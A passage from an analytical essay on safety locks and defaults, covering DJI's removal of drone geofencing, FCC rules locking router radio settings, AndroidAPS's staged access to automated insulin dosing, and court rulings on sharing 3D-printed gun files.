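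The autopilot can't recognise a malicious command from its content alone, even with a faster computer. Stopping the motors in mid-air is normally a disaster, but it may be the right choice if the drone is tumbling towards a crowd. To tell a malicious command from a legitimate one, the autopilot would have to identify the sender, which signing helps it do.

### How DJI's lock worked

DJI introduced its geofencing system in 2013, though no law required it to block flights. A drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted areas and, by default, would not enter them (Fortune, 2015). After a drone crashed in the grounds of the White House, the company added more restricted areas to the map during 2015 and 2016, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

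The map had several kinds of zone, which Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, described as follows:

| Zone | What the pilot met | How to fly there |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message | Just carry on |
| Enhanced warning | A message and a block | Dismiss the block in the app |
| Authorisation | A message and a block | Unlock it with a verified DJI account |
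| Restricted | A message and a block | Ask DJI to unlock it |

DJI first removed the lock in Europe. In January 2024, it began replacing its own zones with official maps in Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Lithuania, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (DJI, 2024). Around Gatwick Airport, near London, one enhanced warning zone replaced several types of zone, according to the drone dealer heliguy's *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions*. Pilots could unlock it on the spot without a verified account. DJI made the same change in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June.

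DJI made the change in the United States on 13 January 2025 and planned to extend it to the remaining EU countries the same month. It turned the American restricted zones into enhanced warning zones for most of its consumer and business drones. Owners received the new map when they connected the app to the internet and accepted an update.

### DJI's reasons and the critics' reply

DJI said it removed the flight lock partly because the lock delayed approved flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve many flights near airports instantly through an automated system, but pilots with this approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for somebody to review the request. DJI called this unacceptable for emergency services. The company also said its zones around airports, based on an international standard, didn't always match the FAA's maps.

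The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS) Geo-Awareness* had already warned in October 2023 of discrepancies between official airspace restrictions and the maps built into drones, and told pilots not to rely on the built-in maps alone. In the United States, pilots' groups had found that DJI's system restricted some areas for no safety benefit and left others without enough protection, according to *study finds drones flying into danger*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). A pilot who took a successful take-off as proof that the flight was legal could therefore be wrong, as could someone who trusted ArduPilot's message about a missing fence.

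A manufacturer whose map is inaccurate has reason to correct it, and the UK regulator asked one large manufacturer to do so. DJI replaced its map and removed the flight block in the same update, but it could have kept a block based on official data. It might also have shortened the delays by accepting an FAA approval as proof that a pilot could fly.

DJI's other main argument was that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible. Regulators had not required geofencing in more than a decade, and had chosen other measures such as *Remote ID*, a signal that helps the authorities identify a drone in flight. FAA (2026) reported fining several operators in 2025 and suspending or revoking licences. But these penalties come after the flight, and Remote ID works only if the drone transmits it. Engadget described an investigation in which the FBI had to look for a pilot by other means because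 the drone may not have been transmitting.

DJI also said that its system had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That claim is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that a drone would by default "not fly into or take off in" sensitive places.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy", according to SkySafe's *DJI’s Move to Drop Geofencing Puts Security Teams on High Alert* (2025). SkySafe, which sells drone detection, suspects that DJI did not want to keep the map current or be blamed for flights its system had allowed. If SkySafe is right about the blame, a company that builds in a voluntary lock may take on a risk that its competitors avoid.

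Mary-Lou Smulders of Dedrone, another company that sells drone detection, told Commercial UAV News that she worried more about amateurs who don't realise what they are doing than about people with bad intentions. Both companies benefit from concern about drones, but Smulders's point is sensible, because a block can protect an amateur who has never looked at an airspace map. Smulders also said that DJI's competitors had never had such a block. Experts quoted in a 2025 story in The Independent wanted the FAA to consider requiring every manufacturer to include one.

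### Whether the lock kept drones out

Two small studies in Florida suggest that the lock worked better than warnings. Both used AeroScope, a DJI device that picks up the signals of DJI drones. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues recorded 258 detections of 77 drones in Tampa over 19 days in 2018. They concluded that geofencing deterred pilots only when it restricted the flight as well as warning them. The related study in Daytona Beach found "sizable reductions" in detected flights in the more restrictive zones.

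Neither study shows how many flights the lock prevented. The strictest zones surround places such as airports, where many pilots would not fly anyway. The Daytona Beach researchers detected drones inside zones that required proof of FAA permission and could not explain how the drones got in. The lock may have stopped two other drones near the airport from taking off.

In later research for the FAA, ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) tracked drones by their Remote ID signals between November 2023 and November 2024, while the American lock was still in place. Around Daytona Beach's airport, 48% of 335 flights went above the height limit shown for their location on the FAA's map. The researchers couldn't match 47% of the flights to an automated approval, though some of these pilots may have had another kind of permission. DJI's lock covered only particular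 zones, so it didn't enforce every height limit near an airport.

The study ended before DJI removed the lock in the United States. The researchers predicted more incursions into protected airspace, but had no data to test this.

### Airport sightings since the removal

The FAA collects reports of drones near airports from pilots, the police and the public. Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives these totals:

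| Period | Reported sightings near US airports |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 617 |
| July–September 2025 | 532 |
| October–December 2025 | 304 |
| January–March 2026 | 320 |
| April–June 2026 | 601 |

The total nearly doubled in spring 2026 but was slightly lower than in spring 2025. More people seem to fly drones, or notice them, in warm weather. All five totals come from after the removal, so they can't show what it changed.

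The Debrief reported a sharp rise in dangerous drone incursions in early 2025, based on FAA figures and incident reports collected by NASA. The timing fits both the removal of the lock and the aftermath of a national scare in December 2024 over mysterious drones in New Jersey, which probably made people watch the sky more closely and report more of what they saw.

Sightings also rose while the lock was in place. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues give an average of 147 reports a month from aircrews in 2016 and 188 a month in the first nine months of 2017. In the year to June 2026, reports near airports averaged about 146 a month. The two sets of reports may not cover the same events, but they show no sign of a lasting surge after 2025.

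A sighting is also weak evidence that a drone was there. In June 2026, the crew of an airliner approaching Newark reported a possible drone, but the FAA found no evidence of an unauthorised one. Three days later, a pilot approaching New York's John F. Kennedy airport reported hitting a drone, but an inspection found no damage. Even a confirmed sighting shows only a risk of harm. The best-known recent collision, in which a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles in January 2025, happened a few days before DJI's American update.

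This evidence does not show whether removing the lock changed the number of incursions. DJI said there was "no evidence of increased risk" from the European change, but it cited no figures, and the lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has looked carefully.

Researchers could study the lock's effect more carefully. DJI removed it at different times in different European countries, so they could compare countries that had lost it with those that hadn't yet. They could also compare DJI's drones with other makes at the same airports. If the lock had been keeping drones out of restricted areas, flights there by DJI drones should have risen after the update, while flights by other makes stayed about the same. Detection equipment would give better data than sightings. *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions* (Wallace, Winter and colleagues, 2023) used it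 to study near collisions with aircraft.

### Operators who mean harm

ArduPilot's security guide covers attackers who try to take over somebody else's drone but doesn't discuss operators who put weapons on their own drones. The project's developers can refuse to help these operators, though an open-source licence can't forbid a particular use.

A hostile owner can leave a configurable geofence off, and signing doesn't stop them because they have the key.

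A company that builds drones with ArduPilot can make the limits harder to remove by marking settings as read-only and installing start-up software that resists tampering. Like the locks on some routers, these locks would restrict owners who have a good reason to change a limit. They wouldn't affect anyone who assembles a drone from parts and installs the public version of ArduPilot.

DJI's lock was somewhat harder to get around, because most pilots couldn't edit the firmware. But people could hack the drone or buy one from a competitor. In October 2026, DJI warned of a pirated copy of its app that lifts flight bans and switches off Remote ID (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*).

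## Locked settings and staged access: routers and insulin dosing

DJI locked its drones voluntarily and could stop doing so, but makers of Wi-Fi routers have less freedom in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the radio regulator, requires them to prevent users from changing certain radio settings. AndroidAPS, a free app that doses insulin, uses staged access, which means new users have to complete a series of tasks before the app will dose automatically. Both measures go further than a safe default because an ordinary user can't easily switch them off.

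### How a router can disturb a weather radar

A weather radar sends a pulse and picks up the faint echo from rain or dust. If a Wi-Fi device nearby transmits on the same frequency, its signal can drown out the echo or look like weather that isn't there. According to NTIA, the US agency that manages the government's radio frequencies, special radars at 45 airports detect wind shear, microbursts and other hazards to aircraft. They operate between 5.60 and 5.65 GHz, within a range that Wi-Fi devices may share.

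Devices on the shared channels have to give way. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the procedure:

1. Before using a channel, the device listens for radar for 60 seconds.
2. While it transmits, it keeps listening.
3. If it detects a radar, it stops using the channel within ten seconds.
4. It stays off that channel for at least 30 minutes.

Radar detection protects the radar, but the device's owner may lose the connection if no other channel is free. An owner who turns detection off gets a steadier connection and probably never notices the harm to pilots and passengers.

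In early 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration reported interference with its radars, and government engineers traced the problem at San Juan, Puerto Rico, to unlicensed 5 GHz devices. According to the FCC's *First Report and Order* (2014), in most cases where investigators at various sites identified a specific cause, somebody had changed the software settings so that a device transmitted in a band for which the FCC had not certified it. Many of these devices also transmitted at high power from elevated places. Some other models were certified for the channels shared with radar but let users disable radar detection. The FCC attributed no case to certified equipment that was working properly.

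Users could make these changes because most 5 GHz devices can transmit far outside the frequencies that any one country allows. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) explains that manufacturers prefer to build one model for the whole world and select the local limits with a country setting in the software. If a user in Ohio can set the router to another country, it may use channels or power levels that are illegal in Ohio.

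### The FCC requires a lock

In 2014, the FCC required makers of 5 GHz devices to prevent unauthorised software changes that would take the radio outside its approved limits. Manufacturers must also prevent users from turning off radar detection. The FCC lets them choose the method, but they must describe it when they apply for approval.

The FCC decided against making every device broadcast an identifier. This would have helped inspectors find the source of interference, but the FCC wanted to prevent the interference in the first place. It also rejected a database of radar locations as too expensive for the small extra benefit. It expected the lock and a simpler set of technical rules to be enough, and said they would have prevented most of the cases it had seen.

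The lock reached users slowly. According to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2015), manufacturers could sell devices approved under the old rules until June 2016, and people who had already installed such devices could keep them for life.

Many router owners feared losing the right to replace their router's firmware. In its *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices* (2015), a guide for manufacturers seeking approval, the FCC asked them to explain how they prevented "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". DD-WRT is a popular replacement for manufacturers' firmware, and most of its functions are unrelated to radio power. The digital rights group CDT (2015) pointed out that manufacturers could comply most easily by blocking all modifications, and that the FCC itself had acknowledged this.

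In the same year, the FCC proposed extending its software rules to more kinds of radio device, and thousands of people commented. More than 1,000 of them used a website run by EFF, another digital rights group. In *Clearing the Air on Wi-Fi Software Updates*, the FCC's chief engineer, Knapp (2015), replied that the FCC had never meant to require wholesale blocking of open-source firmware. The FCC revised the guide to ask only about changes that would take a device out of compliance. Two years later, the FCC (2017) said it would settle the proposed rules on software modification in a later order.

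### TP-Link's settlement

The router maker TP-Link had already begun to lock out third-party firmware by the time the FCC clarified its guide, according to EFF. Linksys, a competitor, was working with open-source developers to let owners install their own firmware within the FCC's rules. Both companies faced the same rules, so the rules didn't force TP-Link to lock the whole device.

In August 2016, TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 for selling routers in the United States with a changeable country setting, which let the routers exceed the approved power on certain channels. EFF and Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) place the violation in the 2.4 GHz band, but CommLawBlog says 5 GHz. If it was 2.4 GHz, the routers could have interfered with other users of that band but not with the airport radars.

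In the settlement, TP-Link also promised to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that owners could install third-party firmware while the radio limits stayed in place. No FCC rule required routers to accept such firmware, so the duty bound TP-Link but not its competitors. CommLawBlog, written by communications lawyers, could not recall another settlement in which the FCC had imposed a duty based on a general policy rather than a specific rule.

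Following a suggestion from the FCC, TP-Link required developers to show that their firmware gave users no access to the frequency or power controls. This could be a heavy burden for volunteers, who would have to satisfy a manufacturer before supporting its router.

### Locking the radio or the whole router

A manufacturer can lock a whole router with one check at start-up, which rejects any firmware that lacks the company's digital signature. Locking only the radio takes more work because, on many routers, the main firmware sets the radio's channel and power, so the radio itself has to reject illegal settings.

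| | Lock on the radio only | Lock on the whole router |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner exceed the radio limits? | No, if the lock holds | No, if the lock holds |
| Can the owner install other firmware? | Yes | No |
| Who can fix security flaws after the maker stops support? | Anyone, except in the radio's own code | Nobody |

The last row also matters to people other than the owner. Attackers recruit neglected routers into botnets and use them to attack strangers, so a whole-device lock can reduce interference with one group of third parties while making attacks on another group easier. EFF complained that manufacturers often neglect firmware once a router leaves the factory. Gingerich (2026), in *What the FCC router ban means for FOSS*, writes that OpenWrt, another open-source replacement, supports many routers for 10 or 15 years after release, or longer. (Gingerich's organisation, the Software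 Freedom Conservancy, helped create a router that runs OpenWrt.) Owners benefit only if they install the new firmware and keep it up to date, and most people probably never replace their router's firmware.

EFF objects that even a radio-only lock leaves closed code in control of part of the owner's machine. If researchers find a security flaw in that code, the owner still depends on the manufacturer to fix it. But this is a much smaller loss than being unable to repair anything, and the owner's claim to full control is weakest where the setting affects an airport radar. The same trade-off arises when lawmakers ask 3D-printer makers to block gun parts, since a lock broad enough to work may also block many harmless uses.

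American policy in 2026 made replacement firmware more important. In March, the FCC stopped approving new models of foreign-made home routers unless the government grants an exemption. Because of another recent rule change, this would also have barred manufacturers from updating the routers they had already sold, even to fix security flaws. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) allows such updates until at least January 2029. Gingerich reads the rules as restricting only manufacturers, so owners could still install software they found themselves. If the waiver lapsed, manufacturers could no longer update these routers, and a whole-device lock would leave owners little ability to do so themselves.

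### What OpenWrt leaves to the owner

OpenWrt has traditionally combined cautious defaults with insecure ones. After a standard installation, the Wi-Fi is off, so the owner connects by cable to set up the router. The firewall rejects attempts to reach the router's controls from the internet. But the administrator account has no password until the owner sets one (the control page displays a warning), and the default Wi-Fi network has no encryption until the owner turns it on.

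As with MongoDB, each setting is fairly harmless until the owner changes another. An administrator account without a password is a small risk while only someone connected by cable can reach it. If the owner then turns on the Wi-Fi without choosing encryption, anybody within range can join the network and take control of the router. OpenWrt could prevent this by keeping an open network off until the administrator account has a password. The extra step would barely inconvenience someone setting up free Wi-Fi in a café.

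OpenWrt relies on the country setting to limit the radio. Until the owner picks a country, Linux, which OpenWrt runs on, generally applies cautious limits meant to be legal almost everywhere. The owner can pick any country on the list, and OpenWrt's developers can't easily check the choice because a router can't reliably detect its location. Some radios also apply their own limits, but where they don't, OpenWrt offers much the same choice that got TP-Link fined.

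### Interference after the lock

In August 2019, the FCC proposed fines of $25,000 each for three internet providers in Puerto Rico. According to Next TV's *FCC Cites WISPs for Alleged Interference with Weather Systems*, the FCC concluded that the providers had misconfigured their devices by turning off a feature and had apparently interfered with the San Juan radar. Ten years earlier, engineers had traced interference with the same radar to 5 GHz devices.

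These cases show that the rules did not end interference, but the cases are weak evidence against the lock because the providers may have been using devices from before 2016, which it did not cover. To judge the lock's effect, researchers would need the number of interference cases each year and the age of the equipment involved. The FCC's estimate that the new rules would have prevented most earlier cases was a forecast that assumed manufacturers' locks would work.

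The FCC could also stop the sale of unlocked devices and fine both manufacturers and users, powers that most open-source maintainers lack. A maintainer without those powers who wants to slow users down has to build the obstacle into the software, as the developers of AndroidAPS did.

### How AndroidAPS opens its features

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). They have to take it, often through a pump that delivers a small background dose all day and larger doses at meals. Too much insulin can make a person pass out or die within hours, while too little does damage more slowly, though a long interruption in supply can also be fatal.

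AndroidAPS is a phone app that receives a glucose sensor reading about every five minutes, predicts glucose levels and adjusts the insulin pump. The developers publish the source code but no finished app, so users have to build it themselves. This keeps the project from distributing an unapproved medical device and discourages people who want something that works immediately.

A newly built copy of the app will not dose insulin automatically. The user has to complete a list of *objectives* in order, and the app keeps the later features locked until then.

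| Stage | What the user does | What the app may do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Connects the sensor and pump, practises the controls and passes a multiple-choice test | Show data |
| Open loop | Reviews the app's suggestions for at least a week and carries out some of them by hand | Suggest changes to the background dose |
| Low-glucose protection | Lets the app act alone for several days | Reduce or stop insulin, but not build up extra |
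| Closed loop | Raises the limit on extra insulin step by step | Raise and lower the background dose |
| Advanced features | Checks the settings again and tries each feature | Adapt to changes in sensitivity and give small extra doses |

The stages are ordered by how much harm a wrong setting can do. During the open loop, a wrong setting produces a bad suggestion, which the user can reject. When the app first acts alone, its most likely mistake is to give too little insulin, which usually leaves time to react. Only after that stage can it give more than the scheduled amount. A user who notices in the first week that the suggestions make no sense can therefore learn that a setting is wrong before it could cause an overdose.

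The app still limits doses after the user completes the stages. It caps the background insulin rate at the lowest of three figures: a maximum that the user enters, three times the day's highest scheduled rate, and four times the current scheduled rate. Suppose the user enters a maximum of 5 units an hour, the schedule peaks at 1.2, and the current scheduled rate is 0.8. The three figures are then 5, 3.6 and 3.2, so the app can deliver at most 3.2 units an hour. Users can change the two multipliers, but the code also sets fixed limits for each type of patient. For example, a single dose can't exceed 5 units for a child or 17 for an adult.

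A determined user can get around these limits. Someone building the app from source code could delete the objectives first, and a parent could select "adult" for a child. But the person who skips the stages usually bears the risk, or cares for the person who does, and so has little reason to cheat. By contrast, an internet provider that disables radar detection benefits while putting others in danger.

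### The CREATE trial

The best evidence on the treatment comes from the CREATE trial in New Zealand, which Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. (Dana Lewis helped found the project that developed the dosing method.) The researchers gave a pump and a glucose sensor to 97 people aged 7 to 70, about half of them children. They randomly assigned 44 to use a modified version of AndroidAPS as well, and the other 53 to go without automatic dosing. Everyone knew which treatment they were getting.

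The main measure was the share of time that participants' glucose stayed between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre during the last two weeks of a 24-week trial. It rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with automatic dosing and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or nearly three and a half hours a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.2 to 18.8 points. Children and adults benefited about equally. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. Two people left the automatic group because of connection problems.

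The benefit is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but the safety result is less certain because 44 people over 24 weeks add up to only about 20 years of use. Even with no events in that time, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 15 per 100 users a year.

After the trial, the comparison group switched to automatic dosing. In a follow-up published in 2023, Burnside and colleagues reported that this group's time in range rose from about 55% to 69%. That supports the main result, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

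The trial doesn't show whether the objectives work. The researchers supplied the equipment and supported the participants, and didn't compare people who went through the stages with people who got every feature at once. The good results could come from any combination of the objectives, the dosing method, the dose limits and the help from clinicians.

Loop, a similar open-source app for the iPhone, has no such sequence of objectives. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new users for six months. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%. They reported 18.7 severe low blood sugar events per 100 person-years, down from 181 in the three months before the study. So people can do well without staged access. But the study had no control group, and people may start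 using Loop just after a bad spell, when some improvement is likely anyway.

### The regulator's warning

In May 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients and doctors against using diabetes devices it had not authorised, after receiving a report of an insulin overdose that required medical treatment. The patient had used an unauthorised device to convert a sensor's signal into glucose readings and passed these to an unauthorised automatic dosing system. The readings were too high, so the system gave too much insulin.

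The objectives offer little protection against this kind of failure. A user may pass every stage with a good sensor and then get false readings from a new one. Marlin's firmware has the same weakness when a partly loose thermistor reads too low. Dose limits help more because they cap the insulin the app can give, whatever the sensor reading.

One report of harm does not show how common such overdoses are, and the FDA did not give a rate. The agency did not reject the technology itself, and in January 2023 it cleared Tidepool Loop, an app derived from the open-source Loop, after the non-profit Tidepool submitted it for review.

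### Whether staged access would work elsewhere

People who build their own dosing app are not typical patients. The Loop users already spent 67% of the day in the target range before they started, more than the people in either group of the New Zealand trial. They also had the time, equipment and confidence to try an unapproved system. The objectives may narrow this group further, because people who struggle with the test or lose patience during the open loop give up. Good results among those who finish may therefore be partly due to these differences.

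For insulin dosing, that selection can be useful. Someone who can't interpret the app's suggestions is probably better off stopping in the first week than handing the app control of the pump. But the same obstacle excludes people who would benefit and could manage with help. The New Zealand trial suggests there are many such people, since its participants did well with an app that others had prepared. Offering that help to everyone would require clinicians or many more volunteers.

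Other tools would find it harder to keep their users if they staged access this way. Someone with diabetes may accept weeks of tests in return for years of better sleep, but a shop owner who had to study for a week before opening a database would install a different one. A short sequence of steps might still work if it taught users something about their own systems. For instance, a drone pilot could first fly inside a small geofence and see the return-home response work before the software allowed longer flights.

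Researchers could test the objectives directly without removing the protection. They could randomly assign new users to the current sequence or a shorter one, keep the dose limits the same for both, and count the wrong settings each group still had when automatic dosing began.

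## 3D-printed firearm files: a hazard no setting removes

A design file for a gun part can't have a protection comparable to a router's radio lock or the stages in AndroidAPS, because the danger comes from using the part as intended. A router still works with its radio locked, and AndroidAPS users have a working insulin system once they complete the stages.

Police trace guns by their serial numbers, and people often call a gun without one a *ghost gun*. Two common kinds are made at home. To make a *kit-built gun*, a person buys a set of parts from a company and completes the almost finished *frame* or *receiver*, the body that holds the working parts. To make a *printed gun*, a person prints the body, and sometimes most of the gun, from a file. The law can regulate a kit's seller, but a printed frame may never pass through a shop.

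Since no setting will help, governments have to regulate what people do with the file and the gun.

| Point of control | Example | Who has to comply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | A ban on sending files to unlicensed people | Whoever hosts or shares the file | Copies already in circulation |
| Printing | A ban on unlicensed printing, or printers that refuse gun parts | The person printing, or the printer's manufacturer | Printing happens in private, and owners can change the firmware |
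| Parts | Serial numbers and background checks for kits | Sellers of kits and unfinished parts | Nobody sells a part that its owner printed |
| Possession | A ban on owning certain guns | The owner | Police may not know the gun exists |
| Use | Laws against murder and robbery | The person holding the gun | The penalty comes after the harm |

### Protecting the shooter and protecting everyone else

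A printed part can break when the gun fires and injure the shooter. The designer and the shooter both want to avoid this, so testing and instructions can help. Some design groups ask volunteers to try a new model before its general release, and publish guidance with the finished file. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, released assembly notes and legal information with its designs, according to its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

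These norms have the same weakness as other warnings. Someone who copies a file to another site can leave out the notes, and the next user may never know they existed. Nobody seems to have counted injuries from printed guns well enough to show whether the guidance prevents them.

The guidance also does nothing to protect anyone the gun is pointed at. Better testing may even put them in more danger, because a gun that is less likely to break in its owner's hand is also a more dependable weapon. A database password, by contrast, protects both the shop and its customers.

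### What police counts include

Figures for ghost guns usually combine kit-built and printed guns. In a 2025 ruling on gun kits, the US Supreme Court noted that police had asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 ghost guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. These figures don't show how many of the guns were printed. Because they count trace requests, they also rise when more police forces learn to recognise and report such guns, and they miss any gun that police never find or submit.

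von Sohsten, in *Is Code Protected Speech?*, cites the gun-safety group Giffords for the claim that printed guns are appearing at crime scenes in increasing numbers, but gives no count. A useful one would record whether the maker had printed the frame or finished a bought one, and whether anybody had fired the gun in a crime.

Defense Distributed's files have been downloaded millions of times, but many of the people who download a gun file may never print it. Download counts therefore measure something like exposure. Police recoveries of printed guns come closer to measuring harm, although a recovered gun may not have hurt anyone.

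Separate counts of kit-built and printed guns are also needed to judge the laws. If a rule on kits leads some buyers to print their guns instead, recoveries of kit-built guns will fall and recoveries of printed guns will rise, and a combined total could hide both changes. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of a file ban, a parts rule or a serial-number law on printed guns. A single state's file ban would be especially hard to study because residents can get copies from elsewhere.

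### The Liberator and its copies

Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed in 2012 to make gun regulation technologically irrelevant, according to von Sohsten. In May 2013, the company released plans for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days, the US State Department ordered Wilson to take them down. The department considered the plans technical data under weapons export rules, so posting them where foreigners could download them counted as an export that needed government approval. The company removed the files, but people had already copied them, and the copies continued to circulate on other sites.

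Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the government could not require it to get permission before publishing. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused to let the company post the files while the case continued. The judges did not decide whether the files were speech. They reasoned that wrongly blocking the files would take away the company's rights temporarily, but nobody could recall the copies if the court wrongly allowed their release.

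This is a good argument for holding back a file that nobody has seen, but a much weaker one for the Liberator, whose files could no longer be recalled. The dissent objected that the government was restraining the publication of lawful, unclassified information merely by invoking national security. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urged the Supreme Court to reverse the decision.

The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company sell its files to customers in the United States. According to von Sohsten, a State Department spokesman later acknowledged that the government settled because the Justice Department expected to lose on free-speech grounds. But several states went to court to stop the release, and New Jersey took separate action.

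### New Jersey makes sharing a crime

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable gun files for the state's residents, saying this violated state laws on public nuisance and negligence. In November, the legislature made it a crime to print a gun or gun part without a manufacturer's licence. It also made it a crime to distribute to an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make one.

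New Jersey law defines "distribute" to include publishing, sharing and advertising, whether or not anyone pays. Lawmakers raised the offence from third to second degree in 2022, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. A person who hosts a file in Florida or overseas could face charges if someone in New Jersey downloads it, as Edwards (2026) explains in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. California has also taken legal action against people thousands of miles away for hosting such files, according to the gun-rights news site Bearing Arms (2026).

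Defense Distributed took its files offline after the attorney general's letter and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In 2020 it began distributing them online again, with screening. It now refuses people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. This slightly resembles staged access, since people must meet a condition before they get the file. However, the screening covers location and licence but not intent, and anyone who receives a file can pass it on.

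### What the Third Circuit decided

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the New Jersey law as censorship. On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of their case. The full opinion is attached to Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026).

The judges treated *coverage* and *protection* as separate questions. Coverage concerns whether the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, applies to the files at all. Protection concerns whether, if it does apply, it overrides the state's law. A court that finds coverage can still uphold the law.

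The company argued that all computer code is speech. The judges held that the First Amendment can cover code, but only if the particular use that the law restricts communicates ideas. Code that merely makes a machine do something, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside it. To tell the difference, courts should consider:

1. the technical nature of the code, including whether humans can read it;
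2. how people use it;
3. who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
4. whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
5. what it communicates, if anything.

In an earlier case about encryption, the Sixth Circuit compared code to a musical score, which, like code, only trained people can read. The Third Circuit rejected this comparison because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. It instead compared code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but have been treated by courts more like a compass than a book.

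The judges didn't decide whether gun files are speech, because they thought the complaint had too little detail. Defense Distributed had listed many file formats and explained that some files were ready for a 3D printer and others were models that people could study and edit. But it had not said which formats were which, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The New Jersey law didn't prohibit some of the files, such as text files about federal gun laws. Defense Distributed claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but the judges dismissed this as a conclusion without supporting facts.

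The trial court had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add the missing details, but they declined. Their appeal therefore stayed focused on the broad claim that all code is speech, and they lost without a ruling on their actual files.

The plaintiffs lost on two other points. The judges found the words "may be used" clear enough for an ordinary person to understand. They also held that the plaintiffs could not bring a claim under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, because the complaint didn't mention anyone who had tried to print a gun and been stopped by the law.

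Supporters on both sides have simplified the result. Everytown Law, which litigates for gun safety, announced that the court had found "no constitutional barrier" to regulating the distribution of such files. That goes too far, because a plaintiff with a more detailed complaint could still win against the same law. In *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026), the Second Amendment Foundation attributed the dismissal largely to "legal technicalities". This plays down the new test, which federal trial courts in the Third Circuit must now apply to other kinds of code too. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said the ruling helps technology companies because the court confirmed that code can qualify as speech.

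### The request to the Supreme Court

On 10 April 2026, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case. In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation petitioned the Supreme Court to take it. They argue that the First Amendment covers any code that communicates, and that courts should consider what the code does only when deciding whether the state had a good enough reason to restrict it. The Sixth Circuit took this approach in the encryption case.

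The order determines who has to prove something first. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, New Jersey would have to justify its law, but under the Third Circuit's, the publisher must show that the files are expressive before the state has to justify the law.

Defense Distributed could lose the case even if the court agrees that its files are speech. In 2001, another appeals court assumed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban was aimed at what the program did. New Jersey could defend its law the same way.

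The petitioners have a reasonable case that their files are a form of communication. Engineers study and edit digital models much as they do blueprints, and the files don't make anything until someone adds software, a printer, materials and judgement. Blackman (2020), one of the company's lawyers, points out in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* that the company has challenged only limits on sharing files, not on how people use them. He treats the possession and use of homemade guns as a separate constitutional matter. On this view, a state could punish unlicensed printing without stopping anyone from reading the design.

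Gun-safety advocates reply that punishing the printing comes too late if the police learn about the gun only after a shooting. The law's supporters can also point out that it covers only digital models that can program a printer. The Third Circuit noted that the law would not apply to a history of the Liberator or a comparison of rifle magazines. A determined person could still find the file elsewhere, so the benefit of the ban depends on how many people would give up if the file took longer to find, which nobody knows.

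The Third Circuit's test is also hard for publishers to apply because it depends partly on audience and use. The same file might count as speech when two engineers discuss it and as a tool when a customer prints it, and a website can't easily tell these visitors apart. Publishing the wrong file in New Jersey is a serious crime, so a cautious publisher may remove lawful files long before prosecutors have to prove a case beyond reasonable doubt.

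Other courts have started to use the test. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida called it persuasive and denied temporary relief to CTRLPew, another company making a free-speech claim, because its filings lacked the necessary facts.

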